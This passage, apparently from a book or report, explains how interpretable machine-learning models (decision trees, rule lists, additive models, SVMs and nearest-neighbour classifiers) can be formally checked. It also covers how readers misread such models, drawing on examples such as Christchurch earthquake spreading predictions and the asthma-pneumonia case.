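Kumar's own study applies exhaustive checks to the physics of earthquakes. During a strong earthquake, wet soil can behave like a liquid and slide sideways towards a riverbank or another open edge, a process called lateral spreading. The dataset covers 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, and lateral spreading occurred at 42% of them. The models predict spreading from four features: the depth of the groundwater, the distance to the nearest open edge, the slope of the ground and the peak ground acceleration (how hard the ground shook, measured in units of gravity, g).

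Kumar wrote four requirements for the models:

- **A (deep water):** never predict spreading where the groundwater is more than 5 metres down.
- **B (shaking):** stronger shaking never lowers the predicted risk.
- **C (distance):** never predict spreading more than 2.5 km from an open edge if the shaking is below 0.35 g.
- **D (flat ground):** the same as C, but only for slopes below 0.1%.

Any model that meets C also meets D. Kumar included D to test whether a model that fails C also fails where spreading is least plausible.

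The first model is an ensemble of 100 trees with 2,380 leaves, trained with XGBoost, a gradient-boosting library. The second is an Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a type of model valued mainly because people can read it. An EBM adds up a curve for each feature and a table for each chosen pair of features, so a reader can plot every part and see its effect. Kumar also trained constrained versions, in which the predicted risk can only move in the physically expected direction as certain features increase.

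To check a model, Kumar wrote it out as nested if-then expressions and asked the constraint solver Z3 for an input that breaks a requirement. B was easier to prove for the constrained models by checking each part separately, because a sum never falls if none of its parts falls. For XGBoost, this took 0.6 seconds, compared with 480 seconds for the whole ensemble at once. (The shortcut can fail on a model that meets B, since a rise in one tree may outweigh a fall in another.)

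| Model | Accuracy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 82.5% | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| XGBoost, three features constrained | 69.3% | fails | holds | fails | fails |
| EBM, unconstrained | 80.1% | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| EBM, only shaking constrained | 70.5% | fails | holds | fails | fails |
| EBM, all four features constrained | 67.2% | fails | holds | holds | holds |

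Some of the faults are large. At a site with groundwater 5.65 metres down, the unconstrained XGBoost model gives a 91% probability of spreading. SHAP, a common method for explaining predictions, ranks groundwater as the least important of the four features at that site, so an engineer reading the explanation could easily miss the problem. The model fails A at every depth limit tested from 3 to 6 metres, so the failure does not depend on where Kumar put the limit.

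Other faults are tiny and hard to find by testing. Kumar ran the XGBoost model on a grid of 1.6 billion evenly spaced inputs, which took 184 seconds and found no violation of C. Z3 found one in 0.19 seconds. The grid missed it because the faulty region, on almost flat ground between 2.500 and 2.505 km from an open edge, fits between the grid points.

The fully constrained EBM narrowly fails A. At a site 3 metres from an open edge with groundwater 5.003 metres down, it predicts spreading with a probability of 50.3%. The constraints force the predicted risk to fall as the groundwater gets deeper, but they don't force it below 50% at any particular depth.

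### The price in accuracy

Kumar trained 33 variants, and none combined accuracy above 80% with full compliance. Only the five models in the table had formal checks on all four requirements. Kumar tested all 33 on B alone, using 120 sampled site profiles per model. This is enough to support the negative finding, because a sampled violation is a real counterexample. Every unconstrained model violated B on most or all of the profiles, and no constrained model was more than 70.5% accurate. The sampling does not prove that the constrained models meet B everywhere, and it does not cover the other requirements.

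The constraints make the EBM much less accurate. A model that always predicts "no spreading" would meet all four requirements and be right at 58% of the sites, only nine points below the fully constrained EBM. Most of the loss seems to come from B. Constraining the effect of shaking alone lowered the EBM's accuracy by 9.6 points, and constraining the other three features lowered it by a further 3.3.

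Requirements A, C and D could be much easier to meet. A developer could add a rule that runs before the model and predicts "no spreading" whenever a condition in one of these requirements applies. All three would then hold automatically, and B would still hold for a model that already met it. Only four training sites fall under C, and none of them spread, so a rule for C would hardly affect measured accuracy. Kumar mentions limiting the output this way as a possible extension but did not test it.

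### When size matters more than type

The EBM, though readable, was also harder to check. Finding a violation of C in the unconstrained EBM took 1,331 seconds with Z3, about 7,000 times as long as for XGBoost, and required a specialised solver. The EBM's curves and tables became roughly 26,000 if-then steps, while the XGBoost ensemble has 2,380 leaves. The solver has to handle all the curves and tables together, whereas a person can look at one curve at a time.

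Knowing that a model is a decision tree is even less useful for judging how hard it is to check, because any ensemble of trees can be converted into a single tree. Attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to every new leaf, and so on, gives one tree with the same outputs. Once impossible branches are removed, the lender's three trees become one tree with six leaves. Kumar's XGBoost ensemble could become a tree with as many as 10¹¹ leaves.

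Aytekin (2022) shows that a neural network has an exactly equivalent decision tree. In a common type of network, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The tree tests whether each unit's total is positive, one unit at a time. The results determine which units output zero, and the network then reduces to a linear formula, which goes in the leaf. Each test compares a weighted sum of features with zero, so the inputs that reach a leaf do not generally form a box.

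Each unit can add a level to the tree, so a network with 300 units may need up to 2³⁰⁰ leaves, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of the branches may be impossible, especially when there are few features. A single layer of 50 units working on two features has 2⁵⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, but at most 1,276 can occur. Larger networks with many features usually still have far too many possible branches to write out or read.

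A checker does not always have to list every case. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani note that Katz and colleagues proved safety properties of a 300-unit network for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. Katz and colleagues' constraint solver worked on the network directly and could rule out many branches at once. The one-pass check that makes small decision trees easy to verify would have had to visit every leaf of an equivalent tree.

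## Can people find faults by reading a transparent model?

People sometimes find serious faults by reading a model, including faults that no requirement covered. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe the best-known case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. A neural network was the most accurate. A rule-learning program trained on the same data produced rules that people could read, and one of them was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

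Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but in the data, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma died less often than other patients. They usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked well enough to cause the difference. A hospital that sent them home because a model predicted low risk would have taken away the care that was keeping them alive. The neural network, which nobody could read, had learned from the same records and had probably picked up the same pattern. The researchers decided not to use it, partly because it could have learned other dangerous patterns that no rule had revealed.

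Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on pneumonia data. It was a sum of curves and tables, like Kumar's Explainable Boosting Machine. It also lowered the predicted risk for patients with asthma, but the fault was visible as one term in the sum. Doctors could set that term to zero, or redraw it, without changing the rest of the model. Removing asthma from the data before training would have been less safe, because the model could then have learned the same effect through related features.

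Ordinary testing would not have exposed the model's fault, which was that it predicted lower risk for patients with asthma. The asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so the low predictions were accurate for them, and a corrected model might score slightly worse. A program could have checked that asthma never lowers the predicted risk, but only if someone had thought to write that requirement. To find the fault by reading the model, a person had to know enough medicine to find the lower risk surprising.

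### Experiments with readers

The doctors in this case were experts examining a whole model before anyone used it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) studied lay people who saw a model's predictions one at a time. They ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants in total.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments. Four groups had the help of a linear model with either two or eight features. For each model size, one group could see the coefficients, while the other saw only the inputs and the predicted price. A fifth group had no model. For each apartment, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate.

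People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, but the researchers found no sign that they followed those predictions more closely than the other groups did. The experiment also included unusual apartments that the model priced far too high, such as one with three bathrooms and only one bedroom. People who could see the coefficients were worse at correcting these large mistakes than people who could not. The researchers suspect that information overload was the cause, and that the extra numbers distracted participants from how odd the apartment was.

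The result counts against the assumption that a supervisor who can see how a model works will catch more of its errors. It doesn't contradict the pneumonia case, because the participants were pricing apartments rather than auditing a model, and they were not property experts.

Professional data scientists have this problem too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) planted common problems in a dataset, watched 11 data scientists use model-inspection tools on it, and then surveyed 197 data scientists. One of the tools plotted the curves of an additive model like the one for pneumonia. The data scientists tended to trust the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the graphs meant.

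The amount of calculation also matters. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out models' outputs by hand, then again after a small change to the input. People did better with decision trees and logistic regression than with neural networks, but their accuracy fell as the number of operations rose. This fits Lipton's point that a model's size can matter as much as its type.

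### Conditions that a decision does not need

Even a reader who follows every step correctly can draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has savings or a job, using this tree:

- If the applicant has savings, approve.
- Otherwise, approve if the applicant has a job, and refuse if not.

A decision tree approves a loan for an applicant who has a job but no savings. The applicant's path through the tree is "no savings, has a job", but the job alone guarantees approval. "No savings" is on the path only because the tree tests savings first. A reader who takes the whole path as the reason might think that having savings would have hurt this applicant.

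The redundancy can be much larger. If any one of 20 conditions is enough for approval and the tree tests them in turn, an applicant who meets only the last one has a path of 20 conditions, 19 of them unnecessary. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) proves that there is no limit to this redundancy, and that even the smallest possible tree for a function can have it. The lender's tree is an example. Testing the job first would shorten the path for applicants with a job, but applicants with savings and no job would then have the unnecessary condition.

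Izza and colleagues also analyse a tree for the game of tic-tac-toe. It came from an algorithm that searches for the best small tree, with the aim of making the result easy to read. The tree's five features record whether player X holds certain squares, here called A to E:

- If X holds A, answer "yes".
- Otherwise, if X holds B, answer "yes" if X also holds D or E, and "no" if not.
- Otherwise, if X does not hold C, answer "no".
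- Otherwise, answer "yes" if X holds D or E, and "no" if not.

Suppose X holds only C and E. The path to "yes" tests all five squares (not A, not B, C, not D, E), but holding C and E is enough, whatever is on the other three. The whole tree is equivalent to the rule that the answer is "yes" if X holds A, or if X holds at least one of B and C, and at least one of D and E. This rule is much easier to understand than the tree's eight leaves.

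Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, measured how common such redundancy is. They trained decision trees with two tools and rule lists with a third, on many public datasets. For each case, they took the explanation a reader would get by following the model and had a program remove every condition it could. On many datasets, at least some explanations had nothing to remove, but others lost 80% or more of their conditions. On the worst datasets, the average share removed was about 50% for the rule lists, about 60% for one of the tree tools, and higher still for the other. In a published tree for diagnosing heart disease, they found that at least 10 of the 19 conditions on one path were unnecessary.

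Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conclude that transparent models cannot be relied on to explain themselves, and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, calls their built-in interpretability a myth. This goes too far unless interpretability means giving short explanations. A decision-tree path with unnecessary conditions is still correct, since everyone who meets all its conditions gets the same label. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev also think most people could not find the shorter reasons by inspection, which is plausible, but they measured only the models and did not test readers.

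### When the rule that applies is not the reason

Rule lists can mislead readers more seriously than trees. These lending rules follow the pattern of a longer list that Marques-Silva uses:

1. If the applicant has a guarantor and owns a home, approve.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant is an unemployed student with debts, refuse.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant owns a home, approve.
4. Otherwise, if the applicant is unemployed and has debts, refuse.
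5. Otherwise, approve.

Suppose an unemployed student with debts, no home and no guarantor is refused a loan under rule 2. A correct explanation is that the applicant is unemployed, has debts and does not own a home. The conditions in rule 2, being an unemployed student with debts, are the obvious explanation but not a sufficient one, because someone who meets them but has a home and a guarantor gets a loan under rule 1. Being a student makes no difference to this applicant, because rule 4 would refuse a non-student in the same position.

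To find the correct explanation, a reader has to look at the rules both before and after the one that applied. This is manageable for a list of five rules, but most people would be unable to do it for a hundred.

### From a sufficient reason to the smallest one

Dropping features one at a time also lets a program remove unnecessary conditions from a tree's path. For the tic-tac-toe position in which X holds only C and E, the program drops A, B and D and keeps C and E. This takes time at most proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features.

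The result is *minimal*, because the program cannot remove anything more, but it isn't always the *smallest* possible reason. Suppose X holds all five squares and the program starts from all five. Holding A is enough on its own, but if the program drops A first, it ends up with two other squares, such as C and E, and cannot drop either.

To find the smallest reason, the program has to consider all the leaves with the opposite label together. Suppose X holds every square except A, so the answer is "yes". The tree has three "no" leaves, and each one conflicts with this position on certain squares:

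| Conditions on the path to "no" | Squares that rule out this leaf |
|---|---|
| not A, not B, not C | B, C |
| not A, B, not D, not E | D, E |
| not A, not B, C, not D, not E | B, D, E |

A reason is sufficient if it includes at least one square from every row. Here the smallest sufficient reasons have two squares: B and D, B and E, C and D, or C and E. Choosing the fewest items that cover every row is the *hitting set* problem, which is NP-hard in general. A person can solve it by eye with five squares, but for a single tree with hundreds of features and leaves, even a program may take too long.

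For most purposes, a minimal reason, meaning one with no condition that can be removed, is good enough even if a shorter reason exists. A doctor loses little by seeing a minimal reason with six conditions when the shortest has five.

### Different trees that make the same decisions

The lender could also use a tree that tests the job first and savings second. It would look different but make the same decision about every applicant. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (McTavish, Boner and colleagues, 2025) calls such trees *predictively equivalent*.

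Here the order of the features in the tree is arbitrary, but a reader may conclude that the one at the top matters most. Some importance scores also depend on this order. Gini importance, for example, credits each feature with how much its tests reduce the mixing of labels. If p is the share of approvals in a group, the mixing is 2p(1 − p), the chance that two people picked at random from the group get different decisions.

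Suppose half of all applicants have savings, half have a job, and the two are independent. The tree approves 75% of applicants, so the initial mixing is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375. Testing savings first puts half the applicants in a group where everyone gets a loan (mixing 0) and half in a group where 50% do (mixing 0.5). This lowers the average mixing to 0.25, so savings is credited with the reduction of 0.125. Testing the job then removes the remaining 0.25, so the job appears twice as important as savings. If the tree tests the job first, the result is reversed. McTavish and colleagues give the same result for a tree that requires both conditions instead of either one. Scores that depend only on the model's outputs, such as SHAP, do not have this problem.

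Equivalent trees are common. McTavish and colleagues listed every tree of depth up to 3 that came close to the best possible score on four datasets, where the score combines errors with a penalty for each leaf. They then counted how many different functions these trees compute. Some of the duplicates were trivial, because the last test on a path led to the same label either way, so they also counted the trees without such tests:

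| Dataset | Trees | Without trivial tests | Different functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest records (COMPAS) | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupon offers | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Breast cancer | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

Even without trivial tests, an average of about 1.7 to 2.6 different trees computed each function. Two auditors could therefore read equivalent trees, see different tests at the top, and disagree about a difference that doesn't change any prediction.

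The order of tests also matters when information is missing. A clerk who knows that an applicant has a job, but not whether they have savings, cannot get past the first test in the original tree, although approval is already certain. McTavish and colleagues randomly deleted half of the feature values in the four datasets. A program that checked whether the remaining values already determined the answer could classify 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases as one that only followed the paths.

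Checking whether two trees are equivalent is easy for a program. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (Marques-Silva and Ignatiev, 2025) compares each leaf of one tree with every leaf of the other that has a different label. If the same input can reach both leaves in any of these pairs, the trees disagree on that input. Otherwise, they are equivalent. The check took 3.7 seconds for trees of 1,203 nodes and almost eight minutes for trees of 6,003 nodes. A proof about whether a tree meets a requirement also holds for any equivalent tree, because it depends only on the tree's decisions.

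### Large coefficients for irrelevant features

The coefficients of a linear model can mislead readers in a different way, because a feature unrelated to the outcome can still have a large coefficient, as Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) show in *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging*.

Suppose a researcher wants to measure a brain signal s with two electrodes. The first picks up the signal plus electrical noise d from the room, so x₁ = s + d. The second is too far from the source to pick it up and records only the noise, so x₂ = d. The best linear model is x₁ − x₂, which equals s exactly. The second electrode's readings contain no information about the signal on their own, and the model uses them only to cancel the noise in the first. But because the coefficients are 1 and −1, both electrodes appear equally important, and a reader might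 conclude that activity near the second electrode falls when the signal rises.

The coefficients still describe the *model* correctly, so checks on them remain valid. But it is a mistake to interpret a coefficient as a description of how a feature relates to the outcome.

Acting on that mistake can damage the model. If someone learns that the second electrode records no brain signal and removes it as irrelevant, the noise it cancelled returns to the output. With noise of variance 4 and a signal of variance 1, the correlation between the output and the true signal would fall from 1 to 1/√5, or about 0.45.

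Haufe and colleagues propose converting the coefficients into a pattern showing how each feature varies with the model's output. For a model with one output, this means multiplying the coefficients by the covariance matrix of the features (a table of how they vary together) and dividing by the variance of the output. In this example, the variances of x₁ and x₂ are 5 and 4, and their covariance is 4. The entry for the first electrode is 5 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 1, and the entry for the second is 4 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = 0. Because the output has variance 1, the pattern is (1, 0), which correctly shows that only the first electrode picks up the signal. The calculation requires data on the features, so nobody can do it from the coefficients alone.

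### Smaller models and computed reasons

One response to these problems is to design models small enough for people to read, such as Rudin's scoring sheets. The results from Slack and colleagues suggest that this helps. But small size is no guarantee, since the tic-tac-toe tree has only eight leaves and still produces paths that are mostly unnecessary.

McTavish and colleagues suggest rewriting a tree as a short formula, like the one-sentence version of the tic-tac-toe tree. This removes the arbitrary order of the tests and gives equivalent trees the same description. It works well for shallow trees but can be extremely slow for larger ones. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev constructed a 45-node tree for which the standard software had not found the shortest formula after almost 42 hours. They also warn that some functions have several equally short formulas, so software that does not always choose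 the same one could wrongly report that two equivalent trees differ.

Computing reasons directly from the tree avoids the formula. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev found one minimal reason in 1.7 seconds on a 1,203-node tree of the same kind. In the earlier experiments in *No silver bullet*, removing the unnecessary conditions took a small fraction of a second per case, even for rule lists, where the problem is hard in the worst case. *No silver bullet* still defends using trees and lists in high-risk work because programs can explain their decisions exactly and quickly, whereas the usual argument is that people can read such models unaided.

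A program that reports only one reason for a decision also has to select which one. The 1,203-node tree has at least 2²⁰⁰ minimal reasons for a single decision, too many to list. A lender whose software finds several reasons for a refusal could show the applicant whichever is easiest to defend.

The program also cannot judge whether a reason is acceptable. For a pneumonia patient with asthma, it might correctly report that asthma is part of the reason for a low predicted risk. Only someone who knew that earlier patients with asthma had received intensive care would realise that sending this patient home could be fatal.

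## When are a kernel and stored training samples part of the model?

After training, a decision tree or linear classifier no longer needs its training data, because its rules or coefficients determine every decision. Support vector machines and nearest neighbours, two other common methods, store training samples and compare each new input with them. A written version of such a model may be useless without the samples.

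A *support vector machine* (SVM) gives each training sample a weight. Most weights are usually zero, and the program stores only the samples with non-zero weights, the *support vectors*. It then scores a new input x with a weighted sum:

score(x) = α₁y₁k(x, z₁) + α₂y₂k(x, z₂) + … + b

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the stored samples, each y is a sample's label (+1 or −1), each α is a weight, and b is a constant. The *kernel* k is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The predicted label is the sign of the total. A weight sets how much similarity to one sample counts, so a reader needs to know both the sample and the kernel to interpret it.

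### Four samples and two kernels

Suppose the training data consist of the four points (±1, ±1), and each label is the product of the point's coordinates. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are then positive, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) are negative. No straight line separates the two groups. With the kernel (1 + x·z)², training gives every sample a weight of 1/8 and sets b to zero, so the score is

⅛ [(1 + x₁ + x₂)² + (1 − x₁ − x₂)² − (1 + x₁ − x₂)² − (1 − x₁ + x₂)²]

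The first two squares add up to 2 + 2(x₁ + x₂)², and the last two to 2 + 2(x₁ − x₂)². The difference is 8x₁x₂, so the score is x₁x₂, which classifies all four points correctly.

With the linear kernel x·z and the same samples and weights, the four terms cancel and the score is zero for every input. Someone who had all the samples, labels and weights but wrongly assumed this kernel would therefore reconstruct a model that gives every input the same score.

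The samples matter as much as the kernel. If someone deletes (1, 1) from the quadratic model without retraining it, the score loses the term (1 + x₁ + x₂)²/8. At (1, 1) this term is 9/8, so the score falls from 1 to −1/8 and the class flips. The other three points keep their classes. Deleting a sample with a weight of zero would not change the score at any point.

### Which kernels allow the samples to be dropped?

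The formula x₁x₂ contains neither the samples nor the kernel. Multiplying out a polynomial kernel always gives such a formula, and once someone has written it down, the samples are no longer part of the model. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) does this for the linear kernel, which gives an ordinary linear classifier.

Higher-degree formulas soon become too long. A quadratic kernel needs six coefficients for two features and 1,891 for 60, which is still manageable, but a degree-9 kernel on 784-pixel images needs about 3 × 10²⁰. Even a short formula can be hard to check, because finding the lowest value of a quadratic formula over a box is NP-hard in general.

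The Gaussian kernel has no finite formula of this kind. It defines the similarity of two inputs as exp(−γd²), where d is the straight-line distance between them. Similarity is 1 when the inputs are identical and approaches zero as the distance grows, faster for larger γ. Far from every stored sample, the weighted sum of similarities approaches zero. A non-constant polynomial grows without limit in some direction, so it cannot equal that sum. The samples therefore remain part of a Gaussian model.

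So does the width setting γ. Suppose an input is at distance 1 from one positive sample and at distance 2 from two negative samples, all with equal weights and with b = 0. If γ is 1, the positive sample contributes 0.37 and the negative ones 0.04 together, so the input is positive. If γ is 0.1, the contributions are 0.90 and 1.34, and the input is negative. The label changes at a γ of about 0.23. (The four points above are so symmetrical that every width gives the same boundary.)

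### Checking a kernel machine

Ranzato and Zanella's tool, SAVer, checks whether small changes to an input can alter an SVM's decision. It uses *abstract interpretation*, which runs the calculation on ranges of values instead of single numbers, so that the final range includes every score an input within those ranges could get. If the whole final range is on one side of zero, the decision cannot change.

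The simplest version tracks a lowest and a highest value at each step. For the quadratic model, if each feature differs from (1, 1) by at most 0.4, the true score x₁x₂ is never below 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. But a program that computes the score from the stored samples finds that the first square lies between 4.84 and 14.44, and each of the others between 0.04 and 3.24. The worst combination gives (4.84 + 0.04 − 3.24 − 3.24)/8 = −0.2, so the program cannot rule out a change of class. No input produces this combination, but the separate ranges don't capture how the squares depend on each other. The third square reaches 3.24 only when x₁ is high and x₂ is low, and the fourth only when x₁ is low and x₂ is high.

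SAVer's second version keeps track of it. It writes the features as x₁ = 1 + 0.4e₁ and x₂ = 1 + 0.4e₂, where e₁ and e₂ range from −1 to 1, and carries e₁ and e₂ through the calculation, collecting all nonlinear parts in a single error term. The total is 1 + 0.4e₁ + 0.4e₂, with an error of at most 0.16. Its lowest possible value is 0.04, which proves that the class stays the same. Neither version always gives the tighter range, so for nonlinear kernels SAVer runs both and keeps the overlap of the two ranges.

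Ranzato and Zanella trained SVMs on up to 60,000 images of handwritten digits, using 45 two-class SVMs that voted on which of the ten digits an image showed. One comparison used images from the first 100 in the test set and allowed the brightness of every pixel to change by up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The verifier SAVer proved that the label stayed the same for 100% of the images with a Gaussian kernel and 96.7% with a degree-9 polynomial kernel. Checking an image took at most half a second. These proofs cover every input near a given image but not the whole input space.

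They compared this with figures read off published charts for DeepPoly, a verifier for neural networks. At the same level of disturbance, DeepPoly proved about 10% of images robust for an ordinary network and 80% for a network trained to resist such disturbances. Both tools are sound but not complete, so a low figure can also mean that the verifier's ranges were too wide. The gap therefore doesn't establish that SVMs are that much more robust.

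SAVer loses precision with nonlinear kernels. *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (Liu, Gu and Qin, 2023) rewrites an SVM as a neural network and uses an optimisation method to compute a lower bound on its score. The tests used two-class SVMs and the first 100 test images from each dataset. The tool proved robustness for the same share of images as SAVer with linear kernels and for a higher share with Gaussian kernels, but it was no faster.

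Rewriting a kernel machine as a neural network also gives an idea of how large it is. For a Gaussian SVM, the network's first layer needs one unit for every feature of every support vector, so 1,000 support vectors with 784 pixels each require 784,000 units. A person has little chance of following the formula for the score, even though it fits on one line.

### When the stored data are the whole model

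A *k-nearest-neighbours* classifier goes further and keeps all its training samples. It gives a new input the most common label among the k samples closest to it. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, the method stores the training data instead of trying to build a general model. Without the data, only k and the distance measure remain. Belle and Papantonis count this method as transparent, but it has no structure in the sense used so far, which excludes the training data.

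The units of the features can change the decisions. Suppose a lender uses k = 1 for an applicant aged 30 with an income of 50,000, and has two stored cases:

| Stored case | Income | Age | Decision | Distance, income in thousands | Distance, income in single units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 52,000 | 60 | refused | 30.1 | 2,000.2 |
| B | 60,000 | 31 | approved | 10.0 | 10,000.0 |

If the program records income in thousands, B is closer and the applicant gets the loan. If it records income in single units, A is closer and the lender refuses, even though the facts about the three people are the same. In a linear classifier, rescaling one coefficient can offset a change of units, but nearest neighbours has no coefficients. Developers therefore usually put all features on a common scale first, and the scaling factors become part of the model.

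The distance measure also affects which sample is closest to the input. Suppose sample A differs from the input by 3 on each of two features, while sample B differs by 5 on one feature and not at all on the other. The straight-line distances are 4.2 and 5, so A is closer. Adding up the differences instead gives 6 and 5, so B is closer.

Even the order of the file can decide the outcome. If the stored samples are at 0 and 2 with different labels, an input at 1 is equally close to both. The scikit-learn documentation warns that when neighbours k and k + 1 are equally distant but have different labels, the result depends on the order of the training data. Sorting the file could therefore change a decision. Such ties are rare with precise measurements but common with yes/no features, where the distance is usually the number of features that differ. Any proof about the classifier has to specify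 a tie rule, and the program has to follow it. (Libraries can also disagree more generally, as Herbold and Tunkel (2022) found in *Differential testing for machine learning*.)

### How hard is it to check every input?

With k = 1 and straight-line distance, an exhaustive check is feasible. An input x is closer to sample a than to sample c if 2x·(c − a) is less than c·c − a·a. This condition is linear, so the inputs closest to a given sample form a region with flat sides. To check that the classifier never approves anyone with a debt ratio above 0.4, a program can use linear programming to search the region around each approved sample for an applicant with a ratio above 0.4. For 1,000 samples, the program solves at most 1,000 linear programming problems with up to 999 comparisons each.

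The number of regions grows quickly with k. If k is 5, an approval requires three approved samples to be at least as close as all but two of the refused samples. With 500 approved and 500 refused samples, there are about 2.6 × 10¹² ways to choose the three approved samples and the two refused exceptions.

Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, work out how hard it is to answer three questions about a single decision when k is a fixed odd number:

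| Question | Straight-line distance | Sum of differences | Yes/no features, number that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that flips the decision? | fast | hard | hard |
| Are these features enough to fix the decision? | fast | fast for k = 1, hard for k ≥ 3 | fast for k = 1, hard for k ≥ 3 |
| How small can a sufficient set be? | hard | hard | hard |

"Fast" again means polynomial time, and "hard" means at least as hard as an NP-complete or coNP-complete problem. The distance measure thus affects both the model's output and how hard the model is to check.

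The second question is easy for k = 1 because a program only has to try one input per stored sample. Suppose the question is whether age and income alone fix a refusal. The program takes each approved sample in turn, copies all its values except age and income into the application, and runs the classifier. If none of these trials leads to approval, no other values can, because a sample that is already closest to the application stays closest when its values are copied. Copying values that differ by r in total brings the application r closer to that sample and at most r closer to any other.

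For k = 3, an input may have to be close to two approved samples at once, and the question becomes hard even for tiny datasets. Barceló and colleagues prove this with the equal-split problem that Shih and colleagues used for naive Bayes. The lender's scoring points from earlier, 3, 5, 7 and 9, can illustrate the proof. The approved samples are at (0, 0, 0, 0) and (6, 10, 14, 18), two identical refused samples are at (3, 5, 7, 9), and distance is the sum of the absolute differences. The input (6, 0, 0, 18) is at distance 24 from all four samples because 3 + 9 = 5 + 7. If ties favour approval, the classifier approves this input.

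The classifier approves an input only where the numbers split equally in this way. If the 9 were a 10, and the samples changed to match, the numbers would add up to 25, so no equal split would exist and the classifier would refuse everyone. Deciding whether such a classifier ever approves anyone is therefore as hard as the splitting problem. The example also depends on the tie rule. If ties counted as refusals, the classifier with a 9 would refuse everyone too.

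These are also worst-case results. In experiments with k = 1, Barceló and colleagues could compute explanations for models with hundreds of features and up to about a thousand stored samples. In one case, the classifier correctly labelled an image as a 4, and the smallest change that made the classifier label it a 9 affected 13 of its 784 pixels. They argue that such explanations are often more useful than the usual practice of showing the nearest neighbours. Someone shown a neighbour with hundreds of features can't tell from it which of them mattered.

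Other tools certify that no small change to a given input can alter the decision. The method in *Robustness verification of k-nearest neighbors by abstract interpretation* (Ranzato, 2024) uses the same kind of range calculation as SAVer and can also certify fairness to individuals. In *Exact Robustness Certification of k-Nearest Neighbors*, Ranzato, Shakeel and Zanella (2025) describe a sound and complete method that divides the input space and uses a graph to analyse which stored samples can be closer than others. They report that it certifies significantly more cases than earlier methods.

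### Changes to the stored data

Anyone who can edit the stored samples can change a nearest-neighbours model without retraining it, so a proof about the current data may not hold after the next update. Some checks therefore cover a range of possible datasets. *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) presents a method for checking whether removing a limited number of samples could change a decision. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to remove ten samples from 1,000. The method's first step uses only the number of samples removed from each label, which leaves 65 possibilities for up to ten removals when there are two labels. This step can prove that a decision is safe, but if it doesn't, the decision needs a closer check.

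Voting limits the damage that a few altered samples can do. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2020) reports that nearest neighbours outperformed the best certified defences available at the time. Stored labels can also be wrong because of past discrimination, for example if a lender refused women it should have approved. *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (2023) presents a method for certifying that a decision is fair to an individual even if the training data contain historical bias.

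Privacy can keep outsiders from inspecting a model that stores training samples. A lender can publish the coefficients of a linear classifier without releasing anyone's application, but to publish a Gaussian SVM or a nearest-neighbours classifier, it would have to release the incomes, debts and ages of real applicants. Without that data, an outside auditor cannot work out the model's decisions from the kernel and the weights, let alone prove anything about them. The lender could let the auditor inspect the samples on the lender's premises, or it could switch to a quadratic kernel, multiply it out and publish the resulting coefficients.

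If a person's record is a support vector and the lender deletes it on request without retraining the model, decisions about other applicants may change, and any earlier proof no longer applies.

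## When do the training solver and the software library change the outcome?

A proof about a fitted linear classifier holds regardless of how training found the coefficients. The *training solver*, the numerical procedure that searches for the best coefficients, therefore matters only when an auditor knows the training recipe but not the fitted coefficients, when a developer retrains the model, or when a team rebuilds it in another software library. In these cases, the same recipe often produces different fitted models.

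### Data with no best coefficient

Logistic regression turns a score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Training looks for the coefficients that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Suppose there are only two training cases, x = −1 with class 0 and x = 1 with class 1, and the model has one coefficient w and no constant (or *intercept*). The model gives each case's correct class a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). This keeps rising as w grows, so no finite coefficient is best, and the result depends on where the solver stops.

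Stopping training at w = 5 gives class 1 a probability of 0.9933 at x = 1, and stopping at w = 10 gives 0.99995. With a cut-off of 0.5, the two models classify every input the same way. With a cut-off of 0.995, only the second model puts x = 1 in class 1, because its threshold is at about x = 0.53 and the first model's is at about x = 1.06.

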